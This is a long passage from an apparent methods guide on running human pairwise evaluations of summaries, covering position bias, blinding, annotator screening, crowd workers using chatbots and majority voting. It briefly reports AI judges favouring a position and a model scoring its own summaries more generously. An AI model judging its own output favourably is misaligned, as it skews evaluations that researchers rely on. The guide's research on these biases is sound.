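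Tang, Fabbri and colleagues left out pairwise comparison because of its cost, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. An annotator who picks the best and worst of four summaries has more to compare than one who sees two, and the best and worst of four usually differ more than the two in a pair. High reliability also doesn't mean that the annotators picked the summary with the fewest errors, since they may only have shared a preference for longer or more fluent summaries.

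### Direct comparisons in other fields

More recent experiments have tested pairs directly, on other kinds of material. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two, with "about the same" allowed. The same three translators judged each text in all three formats. To compare agreement fairly, the researchers turned the error marks into preferences by counting the translation with the better error score as the winner.

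| Format | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German | Ties, Chinese to English | Ties, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, one at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% | 7% |
| Errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% | 12% |
| Simple choice | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% | 16% |

Judging one translation at a time gave the fewest ties, partly because the translators were inconsistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, the translators' marks matched only 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately, compared with 68% when they saw them side by side. Marking a shared error in only one translation makes the two seem to differ where they don't. For Chinese to English, the translators also found accuracy errors side by side that they had missed when judging the translations separately, which is encouraging for judging the factuality of summaries in pairs.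 For English to German, the mix of errors hardly changed.

A simple choice between two translations cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Song and colleagues picked ten pairs of systems that were close in quality. Simple choice found a statistically significant difference in eight of them, while each of the two error-marking formats did so in six. Simple choice ranked one pair in the opposite order from the other two formats, but the difference was not significant. The comparison is imperfect because the translators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

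The apparent advantage of comparing pairs also depends on how researchers measure agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged images, and all five gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs but the same score to only 5.7% of images. These figures exaggerate the advantage because annotators chose among three answers for each pair but five scores for each image. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences on the same 612 pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings, a much smaller gap.

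The largest advantage for pairwise comparison comes from legal writing, but much of it may be due to length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers either compared answers in pairs or scored each one against a detailed checklist. The pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the checklist scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a checklist.

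The better answers also tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker answer was longer. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers. Without the effect of length, the rate at which lawyers chose the better answer would fall from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the checklist result. Length may be part of quality in legal work, since a thorough answer needs more words, but extra length is often a fault in a summary.

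Comparing in pairs would also save less time with more systems. Three answers make three pairs, so the lawyers made as many choices as they completed checklists. Seven answers make 21 pairs, which would take about 40 minutes to compare at the same median times, while scoring the seven answers would take about 33 minutes.

Researchers can get the benefits of comparison and still collect absolute scores. Zouhar and colleagues showed professional translators up to four translations together and had them mark errors and score each translation from 0 to 100. When translators saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the typical gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. But all ten sets of translations scored higher when shown with others than when shown alone. The weakest rose from 58.0 alone to 68.7 in pairs.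 Scores from this format are therefore comparable only between studies that show the same number of texts at once.

### When a comparison is the better format

The evidence favours comparison when researchers want to rank a few systems and annotators can see differences between the summaries but would often give them the same score. Ratings are more useful when most summaries have no fault on the criterion, or when researchers need to know how good the summaries are. With many systems, best-worst scaling or scoring several summaries on one screen is more practical than comparing every pair.

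Coherence is well suited to comparison. Grammar is less so, like repetition in Steen and Markert's experiment, because good systems now make so few grammatical errors. Annotators forced to pick the more grammatical summary would mostly be guessing, so they need a tie option.

Comparing two summaries for factuality can draw attention to details on which they disagree. Many pairs will have no error in either summary, so it makes sense to offer "both accurate" and "both inaccurate" as separate answers. Annotators should also mark the errors in both summaries before choosing, since the translators in Song and colleagues' study agreed most when they did this.

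The evidence on saliency is weaker. In Mieskes and colleagues' data, crowd workers comparing pairs of summaries had an alpha of 0.09 on information content, while trained annotators rating each summary reached 0.26. The two groups differed in training and judged partly different systems, so the lower agreement may have little to do with the pairwise format.

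## Shuffling, blinding and the order of presentation

In a pairwise comparison, annotators may favour a summary just because it comes first or second. They also judge items one after another, so an earlier item can influence a later answer. Researchers address both problems by shuffling, which covers three separate steps. They randomly choose which system's summary appears as "Summary 1" (shuffling positions), the order in which an annotator sees the sources (shuffling items), and which annotators judge which items (shuffling assignments).

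When a paper reports only a "randomised order", the phrase could mean any of these. *HATS* (2026), a collection of people's choices between two automatic transcripts of the same speech, specifies that each participant saw 50 items in random order and that either system's transcript could appear as A or B.

Randomly assigning annotators to comparisons matters most with three or more systems. Suppose one annotator likes long summaries and judges every comparison of A with B, while another likes short ones and judges every comparison of A with C. The results for B and C would then differ partly because of the annotators' tastes. In the design Nguyen and colleagues describe, every annotator judges every pair, so no assignment is needed.

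### A balanced assignment and its key

Flipping a coin for each item is a reasonable way to shuffle positions, but it can leave one system in first place on 60 items out of 100. It's easy to do better. For 120 items with three annotators each:

1. Shuffle the items and cut the list into five blocks of 24.
2. Draw three annotators at random for each block.
3. Use six patterns of first position: AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB. The three letters give the system that each of the three annotators sees first. Within a block, give each pattern to four items, chosen at random.
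4. Shuffle the 24 items again for each annotator.
5. Record every choice in a key, and keep the key away from the annotators and from anyone who decides which answers to discard.

Each annotator then sees A first on exactly half of the items, and no item has the same order for all three. The key for the Harwick bridge story, with the answers on coherence, might look like this:

| Annotator | Place in sequence | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Answer | Vote |
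|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | A | B | Summary 1 | A |
| 2 | 5 | B | A | Summary 2 | A |
| 3 | 22 | A | B | Summary 1 | A |

The labels have to depend on a summary's position, not on the system that produced it. If one system's output were always called "Summary A", annotators could learn what to expect from it after a few items.

### What balancing does to the result

Suppose that a share b of votes goes to whichever summary comes first, regardless of content. The remaining votes depend on content, and a share p of them goes to system A. Ignoring ties, A's share of all votes is:

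| Order | A's share of the votes | With p = 0.7 and b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | (1 − b)p + b | 0.76 |
| A always second | (1 − b)p | 0.56 |
| Balanced | (1 − b)p + b/2 | 0.66 |

A fixed order can make the worse system win. For example, if 20% of votes went to whichever summary appeared first and the rest were based on content, system A could get only 45% of the content-based votes and still win with 56% of all votes by always appearing first. With a balanced order, it would get 46% and lose.

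But balancing doesn't recover the true preference of 0.7. The balanced share can be rewritten as

A's share − 1/2 = (1 − b)(p − 1/2)

so A's lead over an even split shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. The votes cast by position are now split equally between the systems, but they still count, and they pull the result towards one half. Detecting the smaller lead takes more than half as many votes again.

The key also lets researchers estimate b, which is the difference between A's share when it comes first (0.76) and when it comes second (0.56). For AI judges, *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) uses the share of choices that go to each position when the judge sees both orders. The same arithmetic works for people. With balanced orders, the first position gets 1/2 + b/2 of the votes, or 0.60 here. Researchers could work back from b to p, but with 300 votes, a measured b of 0.20 has a margin of error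 of about 0.10, so it is safer to report A's share in each position next to the balanced result.

If all three annotators see the same order on an item, its result can be biased even when the orders are balanced over the whole study. If two summaries are equally good and b is again 0.2, the one shown first gets each vote with a probability of 0.6 and wins a majority of three votes 65% of the time. Voting increases the bias because all three annotators lean the same way. If only two annotators see that summary first, it wins 55% of the time. Drawing the order separately for each annotator therefore makes the result for each item more trustworthy, even where the totals for the two systems would hardly change.

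### How strongly position affects people

The most direct test is to show the same pair again with the positions swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and AI judges, repeated 10% of its pairs this way, and the human answers were over 90% consistent on average. Even if position caused every inconsistency, b would be below 0.1.

Crowd workers did worse in a similar test in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023). On 20% of pairs of answers to questions, the workers chose the same position in both orders. This figure alone doesn't show a preference for one position, because someone choosing at random would pick the first answer both times on 25% of pairs and the second answer both times on another 25%. A preference would show up as a difference between how often the workers chose the first answer both times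 and how often they chose the second, but Koo and colleagues give only the larger figure for people. The workers may have favoured a position or just been inconsistent.

Totals from large collections are harder to interpret. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of chatbot responses. The second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Most of the gap came from pairs in which the winner was only "slightly better", as expected if position matters mainly when annotators are undecided. But the researchers could not rule out that stronger models had supplied more of the second responses.

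The lean went the other way in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which collected human judgements of 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. Excluding ties, annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgements on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. Again, this measures position bias only if each model appeared equally often as A and as B. The evidence is too mixed to support a standard correction, so researchers should balance the positions and measure the effect in their own data.

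Reports of much larger position bias usually concern AI judges. Mikhailov and colleagues also tested twelve language models as judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models picked whichever response was shown first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever was shown second 4.2% of the time. Only 64.8% of their verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, with individual models ranging from 31% to 87%.

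In the SCURank study, Wang and colleagues had a language model rank the same sets of summaries five times. Agreement between the rankings (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.96 when the summaries stayed in a fixed order and 0.03 when they were shuffled. In their own tests, they ran every comparison in both orders for AI judges but shuffled the positions for human judges. This makes sense because a person shown the swapped pair may remember their first answer and repeat it, whereas a model has no memory of the first comparison. Swapped repeats for people work best when they are few, hidden and far apart.

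### The influence of earlier items

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, list three ways one item can affect the next. Annotators who have just answered "yes" several times may feel that a "no" is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. A good item may make the next one look worse by contrast. Annotators may also anchor on their last score and stay close to it.

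To look for these effects, they modelled each answer as

current answer = β₀ + β₁ × previous answer + β₂ × correct answer + noise

If annotators judged every item on its merits, β₁ would be zero. It is positive when answers tend to resemble the previous one and negative when they tend to differ from it.

In one of their datasets, workers read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, which is close to a factuality check. After Mathur and colleagues removed workers who gave the same answer throughout, β₁ was −0.19, so the odds of a "yes" were about 17% lower after a "yes" than after a "no". When workers said which of two events happened first, β₁ was −0.51, which lowers the odds by about 40%.

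Scores for translations showed the opposite pattern. Even for reliable workers, β₁ was slightly positive, at 0.03. It fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, probably because workers were still settling on a scale at the start. For workers who failed the quality checks, β₁ was 0.19.

The translation data also show why a shared order is a problem. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when they followed a highly scored translation than when they followed a poorly scored one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues did not expect this to change the ranking of systems, since the systems appeared in random order and the effect would average out over many sentences, but the scores of individual translations remained biased. They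 recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns the bias into independent noise.

Answers can also drift over a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) had 908 people label batches of 50 tweets. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Boredom or fatigue may explain the drop, but everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so the cause is hard to establish. If tired annotators also check less carefully for factual errors, they would choose "tie" more often towards the end of a session.

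Drift can be sudden. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in papers on language processing, two annotators marked examples that annoyed them. For recent papers, one annotator's rate rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. If a summarisation study collected all its comparisons of A with B on one day and all those of A with C on another, such a jump could look like a difference between B and C. Mixing the comparisons within each session prevents this.

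None of these studies measured sequence effects on choices between two summaries. Such choices should be less vulnerable to these effects, because both summaries follow the same earlier item. An annotator who has picked "Summary 1" four times may still feel that "Summary 2" is due, but if positions are shuffled, this favors neither system on average.

### What blinding hides and what it leaves visible

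Blinding means hiding where each summary came from. At a minimum, researchers remove the systems' names. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also did not tell annotators how many systems there were, or that a person had written one of the six summaries.

Another experiment by Koo and colleagues suggests that reputation can affect judgements. They added an invented statistic to the instructions, for example that 85% of people believed one of the systems was better. The workers' choices followed the statistic 47% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. A well-known model's name could have a similar effect.

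Even with blinding, annotators can still see a summary's length, formatting and style, and whether its tone is confident. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found that the human summaries used a more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, and were shorter relative to the source, while the models' summaries kept closer to the order of the source. After a dozen items, an attentive annotator could probably pick out the human summary. The five models resembled one another in style, so blinding may work better between two models than between a model and a person. Formatting can identify a system even faster, for example if it always uses bullet points or opens with "Here is a summary".

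Length is the easiest of these features to measure. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, while Koo and colleagues' workers did so in only 52%. Neither figure isolates a preference for length itself, because longer responses usually have more content too. For summaries, the effect should also depend on the question annotators are asked. Extra sentences should help a summary on saliency, since they can cover more of the important content, but hurt it on factuality, since they can introduce errors. If the longer summary wins on factuality as well, researchers should check whether annotators are rewarding length.

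### Dealing with length and formatting

Researchers can ask every system for summaries of the same length. For XSum articles, Wang and colleagues' SCURank prompt asked for three sentences and between 40 and 50 words. This makes the comparison fairer, but it no longer tests how much each system would choose to write, which is part of summarising well. Researchers can also let the systems write freely and compare only pairs of similar length. This discards items, and the remaining ones may be unusual, for instance because they come from short sources.

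Dividing a score by length is a cruder fix and can overcorrect. SCURank's automatic score for summary content correlated with length at 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. Dividing the score by the number of words or word pieces changed the correlation to −0.14, so shorter summaries tended to score higher. Dividing by the square root of the count instead gave a correlation of 0.13.

A clean-up script can remove bold type, bullet points and opening phrases from every summary by the same rules. It should leave the rest of the wording alone, because if it corrected grammar, annotators would no longer be judging the system's own grammar. Even removing formatting is borderline, because SummEval counts formatting as part of fluency. Researchers should therefore set the rules before they see any votes, and publish them.

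The least intrusive remedy is to leave the summaries as they are and report the results by length. Suppose that A wins 61 of 100 comparisons:

| Items | Comparisons | A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's summary is longer | 80 | 55 | 69% |
| A's summary is shorter | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 61 | 61% |

If each system had written the longer summary equally often and these two rates had stayed the same, A would have won about 49% of the time. A's lead may come entirely from length, or its longer summaries may be better because they cover more. The answers on saliency and factuality can help distinguish these explanations, although a group of 20 items is too small for firm conclusions.

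Separating small differences in length from large ones also helps. Mikhailov and colleagues did this when they compared AI judges with people on overall quality. The AI judges chose the longer response about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when one response was at least twice as long as the other.

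## Recruiting and checking annotators

Shuffling and blinding achieve little if the annotators haven't read the source. Researchers therefore select, test and train annotators, and check their work as it comes in. They often measure success by how much the annotators agree, although a judgment they all share can still be wrong.

### Who does the judging

Crowd workers from platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific are cheap and quick to find, but researchers know little about them and rarely speak to them. Freelancers cost more, but researchers can answer their questions and correct misunderstandings. Evaluating medical or legal summaries may require domain experts, who are scarce. The researchers themselves understand the criteria best, but they want their own system to win and may recognise its summaries by their style even when they are unlabelled.

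Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, had Mechanical Turk workers rescore summaries that expert judges had already scored for the 2009 Text Analysis Conference. The workers rated eight systems on 44 topics and read two reference summaries instead of the ten source articles. One system, a simple baseline, copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. The experts ranked it first for linguistic quality but sixth overall, while the workers ranked it first on both.

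Excluding the baseline, the workers and experts ranked the other seven systems in the same overall order, except that the workers put the experts' fourth-placed system sixth. The workers could roughly rank systems that were consistently good or bad, but they overrated one that read well and had weak content.

*SummEval* had five crowd workers and three experts score the same summaries. Each worker had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, and the experts had all written about summarisation. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. One inaccurate summary of a story about a palace guard said that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 out of 5 for consistency and an accurate summary of the same story 5.0. The workers gave the two summaries 3.4 and 3.8.

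The workers' agreement coefficient was 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' 0.41 in their first round. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they rechecked large differences and could see each other's scores. A second round can correct oversights, but the higher figure does not measure agreement between independent judgements.

Annotators don't need special knowledge to notice that a summary says £2.4 million where the article says £4.2 million. For ordinary news, patience and an understanding of the questions probably matter more, and researchers can test for both.

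### Tests and training

Platforms let researchers filter workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that researchers accepted. This filter is weak because researchers accept nearly everything. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that researchers approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions from 408 Prolific workers.

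Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, built a stricter procedure on Mechanical Turk. They began with 200 workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The procedure had two selection steps and a final trial:

1. In the qualification task, workers studied definitions and examples of six criteria, including faithfulness and saliency, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then answered yes or no on each criterion for three summaries. The last item contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 workers failed to follow. Only 26 workers passed this check and made at most one mistake.
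2. In the endurance task, workers scored 40 summaries for saliency, which took about an hour. Twelve of the 26 finished.
3. In the reference-based task, workers compared 120 summaries with references and scored how much of the content of each appeared in the other. Eight of the twelve finished within a week.

These eight workers reached an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. But on a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so despite their high agreement, the workers may have been fairly accurate or not accurate at all.

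The design of the first two steps may help explain this. The endurance task admitted everyone who finished it, whatever scores they gave. The qualification task had only three questions about faithfulness and allowed one mistake, so a worker who guessed on those three and got everything else right had a 50% chance of passing.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used a longer test. For each of its five collections, an expert with a doctorate in a related field scored the summaries of 20 sources. Candidates on Prolific scored the same summaries, and their scores had to correlate with the expert's at 0.65 or more on every criterion, including coherence and faithfulness. Of 787 candidates, 167 (21%) passed. Each collection had only one expert, so finding an error the expert had missed would have lowered a candidate's correlation.

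A factuality test can avoid this problem by using planted errors. Researchers take an accurate summary, change one figure or name, and ask annotators which version is better. If the original was indeed accurate, the right answer is certain.

Training can use similar pairs, with an explanation after each answer. The Harwick pair would be a good example because the explanation could cover both the wrong repair bill and whether to accept the inference from "after" in summary A. The test should use different pairs, or it would only measure memory.

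### Time and pay

Zhang and colleagues assumed a reading speed of 130 words a minute. At that speed, a 650-word article takes five minutes to read. If comparing two summaries on four questions takes another three minutes, each judgement takes eight minutes. A study of 120 items with three annotators each then needs 48 hours of work. At $12 an hour, the average wage SummEval aimed for, this costs $576 before platform fees, or $1.60 per judgement.

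Summaries of several source documents take far longer to judge. Gillick and Liu estimated 25 minutes to read ten articles and five minutes to judge each summary, so one judge would need 17.5 hours to evaluate two systems on 30 topics.

Paying a fixed sum per item rewards people for skipping the source. At $1.60 per judgement, someone who spends only two minutes on each earns $48 an hour. Raising the rate doesn't remove this incentive. When Gillick and Liu raised their payment from 7 to 10 cents per task, they had to reject more of the work, perhaps because the higher rate attracted people who wanted to earn quickly. But both rates were tiny, so this result doesn't justify low pay.

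Zhang and colleagues spent $514 selecting their twelve workers, or about $43 each. They paid $1 for the qualification task, or $2 an hour by their own figures, and most of the 200 workers earned nothing more from the project.

### Checks during the work

The usual attention check is an instruction hidden in an ordinary item, such as "choose Summary 2 for this one". *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, placed three checks in every batch of 30 posts and excluded annotators who failed two of them. In a pairwise comparison with three possible answers, someone clicking at random would avoid exclusion under this rule 26% of the time.

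Attention checks catch annotators who don't read the instructions, but not those who read the summaries and skip the source, because the check appears on the screen in front of them. An item with a planted error is a better check for factuality, since annotators can answer it reliably only by looking at the source.

Repeated items show whether annotators give the same answer twice. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* repeated 5% of its samples. An annotator with 24 items would see about one repeat, which is too few to judge that individual, although the pooled results are useful. Perfect consistency is unlikely even from experts. Gillick and Liu found 226 pairs of identical summaries in the conference data, and the same expert had given both copies the same overall score in only 119.

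With three or more systems, researchers can also look for circular preferences, where a worker prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gillick and Liu found that some workers did this when they first tried direct comparisons, which was one reason they switched to ratings. Many circular preferences suggest careless answers, though a single one may only mean that the summaries were close in quality.

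Working time can expose annotators who could not have read the source. Gillick and Liu rejected tasks that took less than 25 seconds, which removed nearly 30% of the work. But a long working time doesn't prove that an annotator was reading. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 25 of their 276 unselected workers who had spent long enough to read the text and had finished at least three tasks, alpha hardly changed.

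### Removing annotators who disagree

Many studies also exclude annotators whose answers differ too much from everyone else's. This removes people who click at random, but it can also remove the most careful annotator.

Suppose three annotators compare 24 pairs of summaries on factuality. Four pairs contain an error only in system A's summary, and another four only in system B's. Annotator 2 finds all eight errors. Annotators 1 and 3 find only the two obvious ones, one in each system's summaries, and answer "tie" on every other pair.

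| Annotators | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 24 of 24 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 18 of 24 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 3 | 18 of 24 | 0.33 |

An exclusion rule based on agreement would remove annotator 2. The study could then report perfect agreement, and its data would contain no trace of the other six errors. Without the rule, the majority would still outvote annotator 2 on those six pairs, but the dissenting votes would remain in the data for someone to investigate.

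*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* excluded annotators whose scores had a correlation below 0.60 with the others' and sent reminders about the guidelines whenever alpha fell below 0.70. The alphas it reports, between 0.70 and 0.84, come from the annotations that remained after the exclusions, so they reflect both the quality of the annotators and the rule that selected them.

Zhang and colleagues filtered the 276 unselected workers with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. A moderate threshold kept 19.2% of the workers and gave an alpha of 0.38. A strict one kept 7.6% and raised alpha to 0.75, but only 18 of the 30 tasks still had any answers, and those tasks averaged 1.2 workers each.

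Gillick and Liu put the same pressure on workers before they started. Their instructions warned that work would be rejected if its scores deviated from other annotators' average. A worker who believes this and notices the £4.2 million has a reason to answer "tie", because most of the others probably missed it.

Disagreement is more useful as a reason to investigate a worker than as a reason to exclude one. One of Zhang and colleagues' workers agreed unusually little with the rest, so the researchers checked the timing records and found that this worker had submitted most tasks in less time than it takes to read the article. They could therefore justify the exclusion without relying on the other workers' answers. Removing the worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

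### Annotators who use chatbots

An annotator can also paste the source and both summaries into a chatbot and submit its answer. The first evidence of annotators using chatbots came from a summary-writing task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries they analysed.

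*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study on Prolific, found that the rate of language model use was about a third. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimated rate was 27.6% without precautions. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image so that workers could not copy its text.

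The rate of AI use depends heavily on the platform and the task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in 2025. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but in over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues measured AI use more directly by matching workers' ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of 712,930 submissions, but the researchers could not see their use of other chatbots, which most of them also used. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, so the problem isn't limited to writing tasks.

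For a majority vote, the danger is that several votes come from the same model. Suppose each of three annotators uses the same chatbot with probability q, and it gives all of them the same answer. The chance that at least two of the three votes on an item come from the chatbot is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

This probability is 0.03% when q is 1%, 22% when q is 30%, and 90% when q is 80%. The majority vote gives good protection at the lowest rate. But Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a few heavy users could still distort a study's results. If two of them judged the same block of 24 items in a study of 120, chatbot answers would determine a fifth of the results.

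Answers also become less independent even when annotators only consult a model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), groups of five people labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme. A majority of the annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they hadn't seen the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they had. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, which would have looked like an improvement if measured by an agreement coefficient.

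Filtering annotators by agreement makes the problem of chatbot use worse. If two annotators copy the same chatbot and a third reads the source, the third is the one who disagrees. Testing annotators against expert scores may not keep chatbot users out either, since GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83 in Zhang and colleagues' study.

A chatbot may also favour its own summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* had five models judge one another's summaries. Human summaries scored 0.02 points higher than GPT-5.4's on coherence when GPT-5.4's own judgements were excluded, but 0.13 points lower when they were included.

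Ordinary attention checks won't reveal whether an annotator used AI, because language models follow hidden instructions easily. A video check can stop programs that complete a study on their own. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites one that 98% of Prolific respondents passed, but only 17% of AI agents. It can't stop a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot about the summaries. Researchers can forbid AI use, record copying from the page, and ask for a short written reason for each choice, which gives them some text to examine. None of these measures is conclusive, and restrictions can lower the quality of the answers, as happened when Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk.

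### What to report

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI use. Most excluded such answers, but six kept them without special treatment. The paper recommends that researchers publish their exclusion rules and compare results before and after filtering. Zhang and colleagues published a Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for such details.

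For an invented study of 120 items, with five blocks of 24 and three annotators per block, the essential information fits in a paragraph:

We recruited 15 native English speakers on Prolific. Of 80 people who took a paid test with ten planted errors, 19 found at least eight, and we invited the first 15. We trained them on six more pairs. We paid $12 an hour, and the median time per item was eight minutes. We forbade AI tools and monitored the page for copying, but found none. Before collecting votes, we decided to exclude anyone who missed two of three planted errors in the main task. One annotator did, and a replacement from the same test judged those 24 items. On factuality, A won 28 items and B won 35, with 41 ties and 16 items without a majority (alpha 0.31). With the excluded annotator's votes instead of the replacement's, A won 29 and B won 31, with 45 ties and 15 without a majority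 (alpha 0.27).

B leads with or without the exclusion, but the exclusion widened its lead from two items to seven. A reader who saw only the results after the exclusion would think the evidence for B was stronger than it is.

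## Combining the votes by majority

In the invented study above, 16 of the 120 items had no majority on factuality. Researchers need to choose a rule for such items before they collect votes, because the rule can affect how decisive the results look.

### Two answers or three

If annotators have to choose between A and B, an odd number of them always produces a majority. Three annotators can only split 3–0 or 2–1, and the summary with at least two votes wins. If "tie" is also allowed, all three may give different answers:

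| Votes | Result |
|---|---|
| At least two for A | A wins |
| At least two for B | B wins |
| At least two for "tie" | Tie |
| One for A, one for B, one for "tie" | No majority, usually counted as a tie |

Wang and colleagues followed this rule in their SCURank study and counted 1–1–1 splits as ties. This is simple, but it treats two different situations as the same. In the invented study, it would raise the number of ties from 41 to 57. Readers might think that annotators had seen no difference on almost half the items, although on 16 of them two people had preferred opposite summaries. It's better to report the 1–1–1 splits separately.

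With five annotators, a summary needs three votes to win. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) uses this threshold and records a 2–2–1 split as a tie. This is reasonable when A and B get two votes each and one annotator chooses a tie, but less so when A gets two votes, B gets one and two annotators choose a tie, because A is then ahead among the annotators who had a preference.

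Majority voting is harder with an even number of annotators, because they can split evenly. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two experts and two crowd workers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so the tie-breaking rule decided half of the expert "majorities". The experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners on 2.5% of items when every split counted as a tie, but on 29.8% when a split went to A if either annotator had chosen A, and to B otherwise. Four of the five rules that Jha tried gave the same overall ranking of the six chatbots, but the results for single items differed greatly depending on the rule.

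Another solution, used in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), is to add a third or fifth annotator when the votes are tied. This works when there are two possible answers, but with three, the extra vote may leave the item undecided.

The number of ties also depends on who is voting. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one annotator never answered "tie" when comparing images, while another chose it for 25.7% of pairs. Two people who often choose "tie" can turn an item into a tie even if the third sees a clear difference. Instructions should therefore specify how small a difference must be to count as a tie.

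### Why a majority can beat a single annotator

The mathematical case for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, and that each of three annotators independently picks it with probability p. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability

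p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| One annotator (p) | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.593 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 |

Voting helps most when annotators are already fairly good. Three people who are each right 70% of the time reach 78% by majority vote, but three who are each right 55% of the time gain only 2.5 percentage points.

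By Condorcet's theorem, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if two conditions hold. The first is that each voter is right more often than not. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, as the last row shows.

When "tie" is a third possible answer, the formula still gives the chance that the correct answer gets at least two of three votes. If three people each guess at random among the three answers, each is right a third of the time, and the correct answer wins a majority only 26% of the time.

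The second condition is that the voters' errors are independent. Keeping annotators apart doesn't ensure this, because people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes from common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Annotators of summaries read the same source, the same two summaries and the same instructions, and a misleading sentence in any of these can cause them all to make the same error.

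Dietrich and List made this argument about courtrooms in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If a witness lies convincingly, a thousand jurors who hear the same testimony will probably be as wrong as twelve.

### How shared errors cancel the gain

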